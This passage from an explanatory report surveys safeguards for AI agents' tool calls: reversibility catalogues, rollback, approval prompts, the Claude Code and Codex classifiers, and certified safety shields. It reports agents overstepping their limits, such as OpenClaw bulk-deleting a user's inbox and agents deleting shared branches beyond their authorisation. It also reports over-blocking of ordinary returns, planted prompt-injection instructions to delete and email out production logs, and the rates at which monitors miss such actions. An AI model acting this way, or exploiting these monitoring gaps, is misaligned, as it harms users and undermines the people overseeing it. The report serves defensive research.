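An agent's software can also look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written catalogue of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a call that would change something, the program looks up the relevant database entries, then works backwards from the proposed change to try to assemble a sequence of inverse actions.

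Every step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, based on one of five kinds of entry, T1 to T5:

| Entry | Way back | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the change | w |
| T2 | Exact recovery, if a stated condition holds now | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | None, because the action uses something up | 0 |
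| T5 | None, because the effect lies outside the system | 0 |

The weight w is the catalogue author's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one step that can't be reversed brings it to zero. POLAR blocks the call if the sequence's score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, a cancellation fee with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855, which passes.

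Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. On shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, by as much as 0.24. There, POLAR often blocked ordinary requests to return or exchange delivered goods.

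The search may contribute little to the gains. The airline catalogue contains no T1 entries, so a version of POLAR limited to T1 refused almost every change. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, that version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blanket refusal could explain the whole benefit, perhaps because weak agents often make changes they shouldn't. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR never tests the inverse actions, so a wrong catalogue entry can make an irreversible action look reversible.

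### How much of the toolbox is reversible?

*Revisable by Design* asks how much freedom an agent has to change course when its user changes their mind halfway through. It summarises a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = number of tools that only read or that make exactly reversible changes / number of all available tools

If 15 of an agent's 20 tools are of this kind, its ratio is 0.75. The paper's central result follows from its definitions. When a completed action conflicts with the user's new wishes, a read needs no undoing, an exactly reversible change needs only its inverse, and a compensable action always needs something more. If the action was irreversible, no planner can fully satisfy the new request. Better tools can reduce what undoing requires, for example if a service adds a way to cancel, but a better model can't.

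The paper also proposes a procedure for handling a change of plan. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, rolls back to just before it, and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A separate copy of the same model rated the two methods' results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference too small to be meaningful.

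The rollback procedure's quality score fell with the share of reversible tools, from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 when a quarter were. Irreversibility explains only part of this decline, because the score also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew the final request from the start and so had nothing to undo.

The ratio is a limited guide to where control belongs. It counts tools rather than calls, and the paper's estimate of how many costly actions to expect holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Agents don't seem to, since 21.5% of tools are in R4 but only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. The ratio also gives every tool the same weight, so an agent with 19 harmless tools and one that erases the company's database scores 0.95.

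### Saved copies and the work that came after

If better tools make mistakes less harmful, an operator could try to make more actions undoable, but few designs for long-running agents do this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. That count includes reverting an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three.

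The simplest method is to save a copy before each change. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on four small text files. An agent edited each file, and in some cases a colleague then made a later edit. They tried three ways to undo the agent's change, with the same result for all four files:

| What the colleague did | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
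|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

In the second and third rows, restoring the copy brings back the exact file that existed before the mistake but also destroys legitimate work. A check that only compared the file with the original would report success. The more careful methods sometimes leave the agent's mistake in place until a person can sort it out.

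The Git undo command that Waghmare and Sufi tested steps back one version. If a colleague had added a version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the branch's current history and left the agent's in place. Even when no colleague had added anything, the command failed if the agent had been in the middle of merging two lines of work, because it didn't restore Git's record of the unfinished merge.

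In a small database, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state, but also deleted the colleague's row. A more selective undo worked better when the agent changed an entry. The test program saved the old value and restored it only if the entry still held the agent's value. This preserved later changes to that entry and to other rows.

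A saved copy also has to contain what was lost. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. A backup is also no help if the agent's password lets it delete both the backup and the original.

Saving private copies of files would have avoided few approval requests in the replayed runs. Only 15 of the 59 additions to files qualified for a private copy. Treating those 15 as restorable removed one approval request from the harmless runs, leaving 1,903. Copies helped so little because most requests concerned bookings, orders and accounts, and a private copy can't undo what an outside company has already done.

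### Delays, transactions and other people

Delaying an action's effect leaves time to undo it. If a service holds deleted files for 30 days, a deletion can be reversed during that time, provided that somebody notices and the agent or an administrator can restore the files. An outbox that holds messages for an hour lets an email be cancelled before it goes out. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a job offer sent before the company has approved the hire. Holding the letter until the approval arrives prevents the error, but once the letter is sent, the company can only withdraw it awkwardly. Some tasks don't allow a delay, such as negotiating a price, where the agent has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond.

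Databases offer a stronger tool, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. An agent can cancel a transaction only while it is still open. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the database tool finalised each change before reporting back, so a later command to cancel had no effect.

Transactions are harder to arrange when the changes happen at separate companies. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent €100 over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the €900 is lost even though each call worked as intended. If both companies had offered temporary holds, the agent could have checked the total before committing to either booking.

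Compensation can cause harm if the agent doesn't know what happened. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection fails before a reply arrives. If it pays again, it may have paid twice. If it requests a refund, it may receive money for a payment that never went through. If it assumes success, the bill may remain unpaid. Inside a database, a recovery procedure eventually settles whether a transaction took effect, but an outside service may not have one. The service can let the agent look up the payment's status, or accept an identification number with each request so that it can ignore repeats.

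Software can at least show users what it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system whose rollback screen lists the steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. A user who sees this screen won't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

Such screens do not cover what other people do in response to the agent's actions. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. If the supplier has already bought materials, the agent has no command that can reverse the purchase, even if the withdrawal succeeds completely. The agent's software can control only whether and when the supplier sees the offer, so any check has to come before the agent sends it.

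## How well do approval prompts and classifiers stop dangerous tool calls?

Coding agents usually run several checks before a tool call takes effect. In Claude Code's auto mode, a call takes roughly the following path, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation.

1. *Fixed rules.* The scaffold compares the call with rules that the user or an administrator has written. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule normally lets it run.
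2. *Automatic approval.* Calls that only read go ahead, as do edits to files in the working directory. There are a few exceptions, such as changes to the agent's own settings.
3. *Classifier.* A second language model judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. *Human approval.* If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

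A sandbox can work alongside these steps. It limits which files and network addresses a command can reach once it runs, whoever approved it.

Deny rules take priority, so no allow rule can make an exception to one. If a deny rule names a whole tool, Anthropic explains, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context, so the rule works as a pre-shield. If it names only some uses of the tool, Claude Code blocks those calls when the model attempts them, so the rule works as a post-shield. For shell commands, this second kind of rule matches the command's text rather than its effect, so Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold.

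### A rule in the prompt is not a gate

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted a large amount of email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was running the agent on a computer in her home. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", as TechBriefly (2026) reports. The same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

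Her real inbox was larger, and processing it filled the model's context, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier text to make room, a process called compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that compaction removed Yue's instruction and the agent began deleting mail in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the whole inbox. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

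Her rule existed only as text in the model's context, so nothing enforced it once compaction removed that text. A gate in the scaffold would still have stopped each deletion. Weeks of testing probably didn't reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

Claude Code has the same division. The standing instructions that developers often keep in a file called CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what the scaffold allows. Auto mode falls in between, because its classifier treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But the classifier rereads the remark from the conversation at every check, so compaction can remove that boundary too. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

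Many safety rules don't fit that form. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, using a language model to identify 870 security rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample of the model's labels. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "never run npm publish" because the scaffold can recognise the command that publishes a software package, but "never put customer secrets in logs" requires someone to judge what counts as a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no sign of which one the software can enforce. The search found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those.

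### How auto mode decides

A classifier is an attempt to enforce the rules that need judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers of calls:

| Tier | Calls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, searching and other actions that change nothing, plus calls covered by the user's narrow allow rules | Run at once |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Run at once, since the user can review the edits through version control |
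| 3 | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Go to the classifier |

The first two tiers are a rough version of the free region, defined by the kind of call rather than by the full state. When users switch to auto mode, Claude Code also suspends broad allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because under those rules the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

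The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call. Most calls pass. If the answer is to block, the model sees the same material again in the second stage and reasons before deciding whether to lift the block. The second stage reviews only blocked calls, so any dangerous call the first stage misses goes through.

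Auto mode tests whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is meant to block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

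In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to talk the classifier into approving a call. Leaving out the results keeps the classifier from seeing instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, but it also removes useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

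When a tool call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session.

### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls:

| What was measured | Calls | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops among employees' real calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
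| Missed hazards among real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed hazards among synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to do the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage reduces false stops from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions.

The 17% figure is the most relevant one for an ordinary user, but also the least certain. It amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

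In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared code's history. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

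### Codex puts the sandbox first

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on the sandbox. By default, it runs with no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under its "on-request" policy, the agent works freely inside these limits and asks when it needs to go beyond them. The user answers by default, but OpenAI also lets users hand the decision to a second agent. The two automatic checks differ in several ways:

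| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it checks | Most calls other than reading and editing in the working directory | Calls that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval |
| Information it gets | User's messages, standing instructions and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

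OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 agent actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. The reviewer refused seven actions, and the agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The paper advises users who see too many harmless requests to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

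The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. OpenAI ran this test on its own product and used different cases from Anthropic's, so the two companies' rates can't be compared directly.

In the file-tidying example, the sandbox would hold the copy of the data, and fetching the password would require a review. But a sandbox only limits what an agent can reach. It doesn't ensure that the agent's actions can be undone. If the only copy of a file is in the workspace, the agent may be able to delete it without a review. Claude Code's classifier is meant to stop the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

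### Human approvers and the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published its case for making auto mode the default. It reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users may examine a plan for a whole job more closely than a single command, though many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous.

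The approval rate alone can't show how often people miss real dangers. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals imply these results:

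| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so asking them about every command it allowed would have added very little protection.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't explain why testers missed about 83% near the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

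The testers had none of their own data at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should favour a classifier, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. But the finding that people approve too readily has some independent support. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

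Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work to begin with. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, one engineer says he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure.

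Two outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

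Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With permission checks off, 0.09% succeeded, so the models provided most of the protection. In Codex, Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%, though OpenAI has since updated it.

Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on nearly all plans. The documentation still warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

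### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

Independent researchers got much worse results with less obvious cases. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. The researchers deliberately left some limits out of the requests. For example, one request was to delete old experiment files, without specifying that only the user's own files should be deleted.

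Yang and colleagues recorded each checker's decisions. They then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | After stating the limits | Authorised actions blocked | After stating the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

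With the original requests, the checkers did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. A more capable model would not have given a checker access to these rules. The user could have supplied them, so asking a person makes sense here even though people are poor at spotting dangerous commands.

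Stating the limits also improved the agents' own behaviour. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Instructions in a prompt can therefore prevent many mistakes, though they can't guarantee anything. But Yang and colleagues wrote complete and correct limits from the answer key, which real users would find hard to match. The test also involved only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, and the number its classifier missed ranged from 10 to 16 across repeated checks.

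Some remaining errors came from missing facts. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does, therefore protects the classifier from hidden instructions but makes it somewhat less accurate.

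Codex's reviewer made a different error. It rated how well the user had authorised each action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 out-of-scope actions low authorisation and medium risk, yet approved 16 of them. For 15 of those, its explanation described the action as reversible, narrow or small. A check that concentrates on severe harm can therefore let an agent do something the user has forbidden.

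### Do fewer prompts get more attention?

If people stop reading approval prompts because there are too many, they should answer more carefully when a scaffold prompts them only near irreversible harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every routine request uses up attention that reviewers will need for a dangerous one, so asking for approval more often can be less safe. It bases this on a model of reviewers who tire, not on a study of people. User complaints are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

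The closest experiment doesn't support concentrating caution near irreversible harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. One group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions. A second group saw only ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, because a model had already approved the other eight.

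The first group approved the overreaching actions 40.3% of the time and the second 46.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seeing fewer prompts did not visibly make participants more attentive. But they spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so they hardly had time to tire, and the experiment provides little evidence about a developer who answers prompts all day.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them with about 11 prompts each. When one of these prompts showed an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Yan's data can't show why the rate was so high, but writing the rules didn't make people stricter when the prompts arrived.

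Other experiments have tested related questions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the checks during the task, which reduced the time per task by 13.5%. The study measured time and preference, not whether people noticed dangerous actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave 80 reviewers different amounts of information about each action but kept the number of decisions the same. None of these experiments varied the number of prompts over a long working session and measured how many dangerous actions people caught.

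Hospitals have used warnings for longer, but their evidence is mixed. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals that warned staff about dangerous drug combinations. Staff at the hospital that sorted its warnings by severity accepted 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the hospital that didn't. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that something besides attention may have contributed, such as a system that prevented staff from overriding those warnings.

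*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied clinics where the less important drug warnings were filtered out. Staff still accepted only 40% of the remaining warnings, but reviewers judged 68% of a sample of the overrides to be appropriate. People may therefore have a good reason to dismiss a warning, and they probably have one for many approvals in Claude Code.

The information in an approval prompt may matter as much as how often the prompt appears. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to a file, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. The survey can't establish that the diffs caused this, but they give a person something specific to check. A deletion prompt could similarly list the affected files and show whether a backup exists.

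Some users already choose which actions need their approval. The engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Both require human approval where a mistake would reach someone else, but neither account shows how carefully they read the remaining prompts.

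## Can a risk limit be proved for an agent built on a language model?

Approval prompts and classifiers have measured error rates, but those rates describe only the agents and commands that someone tested. A company that can accept a 10% chance of losing its data would rather have a proof that the chance stays below 10%, preferably one that still holds if the model changes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from a search that ended in May 2026 and found no system that gave a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task.

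In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) proved, under stated assumptions, an upper limit on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task of limited length. They compute the limit from ordinary logs, and it applies to every agent that obeys their shield.

### From a transcript to a few facts

A language-model agent can base its next action on its entire transcript, meaning every prompt, call and reply so far. There are far too many possible transcripts to list, so Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent can write to files or is inside a protected directory. Ten facts give at most 1,024 states. The engineer also sorts tool calls into a fixed number of types. One type, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the job.

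Three facts are enough to distinguish states A, B, C and H for the file-tidying agent: whether it holds the password, whether a deletion is in the queue, and whether the live data is gone. Deleting a copy and deleting the live data have to be separate types of call, because they have different results.

The facts must determine how likely each result of a call is, which is more than an agent needs to do its job. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) searched for short summaries that could replace an agent's history in two text-based test environments. The summaries reduced the text that the model had to read by up to 71%, with about the same success rate. But each summary only has to let one particular agent do its tasks. If that agent never deletes anything, the summary can leave out whether a backup exists, which a proof that covers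 every agent must include.

### From logs to a limit

Baheri and Wei then estimate from the logs what each type of call does in each state. If 950 of 1,000 logged cancellations succeeded, the estimated failure rate is 5%. The true rate may be higher, so they surround the estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities that the logs can't rule out. Its radius is

β = √[(2 / n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) × R / δ)]

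Here n is the number of logged examples, m the number of possible results, R the number of state-action pairs with an uncertain result, and δ the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. Within the set, at most β/2 of the probability can move from harmless results to harmful ones. Suppose cancelling is the only uncertain call, it can only succeed or fail, and δ is 5%. If 5% of the logged cancellations failed, the worst failure rate in the set is:

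| Logged cancellations | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 6.4% |

The formula is valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. In real logs, how often an action appears depends on how earlier actions turned out. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a sample size n for each pair before looking at the logs, use exactly the first n examples and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n examples, its confidence set contains every possible split of probability among its listed results.

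The limit comes from a recursion over the number of steps left, k:

Limitₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over all q in the confidence set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′) × Limitₖ₋₁(s′)

The limit is always 1 in a harm state and 0 after HALT. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other state. This is the highest-risk formula from reachability analysis, except that it counts steps and also takes the worst case over the probabilities.

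The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the following holds for every state s, every k up to the length of the job, and every agent that obeys the shield:

chance of harm within k steps ≤ Limitₖ(s)

The proof has two parts. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence set contains the true probabilities. Second, if the limit is correct with k − 1 steps left, it is also correct with k steps left. The agent's next action is always a permitted one, so its true risk cannot exceed the maximum in the recursion.

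The second part doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the agent may use its whole transcript, act at random or try to do harm. The logs only have to show how the environment responds to calls, and a file system responds to a delete command the same way whichever model issued it. A company can therefore replace the model without a new proof. Baheri and Wei point out that shields have always covered every agent in this way. Their contribution is to obtain the guarantee from logs that nobody designed for the purpose.

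Because the limit applies to the whole job, it also covers repeated risks. Suppose the shield permits deletions in B and the company has 1,000 logged cancellations. An agent that starts in B and always cancels has a limit of 9.3% over two steps. In four steps it can queue two deletions, which raises the limit to 17.7%. A company with a 10% limit would have to forbid "delete" in B or add a fact that records whether the agent has already queued a deletion.

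### Removing one action at a time

The theorem holds for any shield, even one that permits only HALT, which is perfectly safe but prevents the agent from doing any tasks. Baheri and Wei's algorithm is designed to forbid as little as possible.

1. Permit every action and compute the limit.
2. If the limit is too high, find the most dangerous behaviour that the shield still permits and list the actions it uses.
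3. For each of these actions, calculate how far the limit would fall if the shield forbade it.
4. If a single removal would bring the limit within the tolerated risk, choose one that does so with the least to spare. Otherwise, choose the action with the largest fall in risk relative to its cost.
5. Repeat until the limit is low enough.

Forbidding an action in a state interferes more with the task the more often a policy that pursues the task would use it there. The algorithm therefore first forbids actions that the task never uses, since removing them has almost no effect on it. The algorithm also gives priority to removals that leave a route to the goal.

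Without these costs, the algorithm could meet the limit with very few removals, for example by forbidding the few moves that lead out of the agent's starting corner, but this would also make the task impossible. With them, it forbids the moves that lead into the hazard. In the file example, it would forbid "delete" in B, which the task never requires, and still let the agent fetch the password in A.

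The algorithm picks one removal at a time without planning ahead, so it may forbid more than necessary. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that permits every policy that is safe under the model learned from samples and blocks every policy that isn't. This seems to contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that a guard can't do both in general.

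Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states before each step. In Heck and colleagues' example, with two equally likely states and a 50% limit, the agent could allot 100% to one state and 0% to the other, and the shield would then enforce that division. A language model doesn't normally provide such a budget, so the scaffold would have to. Baheri and Wei's shield needs only a list of permitted actions for each state.

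### Tests on a grid and in a file sandbox

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a problem where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid from one corner to the opposite corner in at most 16 steps, and the nine squares in the middle were harm states. Moves slipped 16% of the time. Without a shield, the worst possible agent almost always ended in a harm state.

The algorithm built a shield from 12,000 logged runs for a tolerated risk of 10%. The certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An agent programmed to do as much harm as the shield allowed reached the middle in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. Baheri and Wei repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the 10% limit.

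The difference between 7.2% and 0.9% is mostly due to limited data. With ten times as many runs, the certified risk of the same shield fell to 2.3%. Because the method discarded surplus examples, the shield also forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the method had been able to use every example.

The second environment imitated a file system. The agent had to change a file in a production directory, but only after obtaining confirmation. It could do harm in two ways. One was to give itself write access to production before confirmation and then write or delete there. The other was to delete something elsewhere and then send a message. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either, so the logs contained no example of harm. They built five shields from logs of this kind and averaged the results over 200 repetitions:

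| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its estimates | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that relied on its estimates treated any harm not yet observed as impossible. Baheri and Wei's shield is built on the assumption that an untried call could have any of its listed results, so it forbids the call only if one of those results could lead to harm. This rule excluded about four of the 96 pairs.

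The scripted agent succeeded 99% of the time with each of the five shields. Even the rule that forbade 80.2% of the pairs didn't hinder it, because the logs came from that agent and contained its usual actions. An agent that worked differently would have had many more of its usual actions forbidden.

### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then put language models behind a shield built from the scripted agent's logs, without adjusting the shield. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without randomness in its answers. Including the scripted agent, they tested seven controllers and ran each one 150 times. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

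When the shield blocked a call, the software asked the model to choose again, and it halted the job after the fourth refusal in a row. The results for the scripted agent and the three models without randomness were:

| Agent | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
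| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in harm. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to give itself write access before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model often went back for the confirmation, so its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Halting each run at the first blocked call would have prevented this improvement. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began every run with the forbidden call and never completed the task.

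The 7-billion-parameter model did harm only when attacked with a planted instruction, which succeeded in 31 of 39 runs without the shield. The shield blocked the deletion in all 39 runs and blocked no other action. It stopped the agent one step before the email that would have completed the harm, perhaps because the logs contained no example of what follows such a deletion.

These are small models from 2024, much weaker than the ones people now use as agents. Under the theorem's assumptions, a stronger model couldn't exceed the limit either. Those assumptions are easy to satisfy in the sandbox, which Baheri and Wei designed with few tools and known routes to harm. In a company's real systems, a stronger agent would be more likely to find a route that the engineer had overlooked. The experiment provides little evidence about that risk.

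### What the proof takes for granted

The engineer has to list every possible result of each call. Adding unnecessary results only makes the limit looser, but leaving one out can make it false. Suppose the list for "cancel" in state C contains only a return to B. The method then has nothing to estimate, and it certifies that deletions carry no risk. The engineer could discover the mistake from the logs only if they contained a failed cancellation. For a shell command that can run any program, it may be impossible to write a list that is both complete and detailed enough to be useful.

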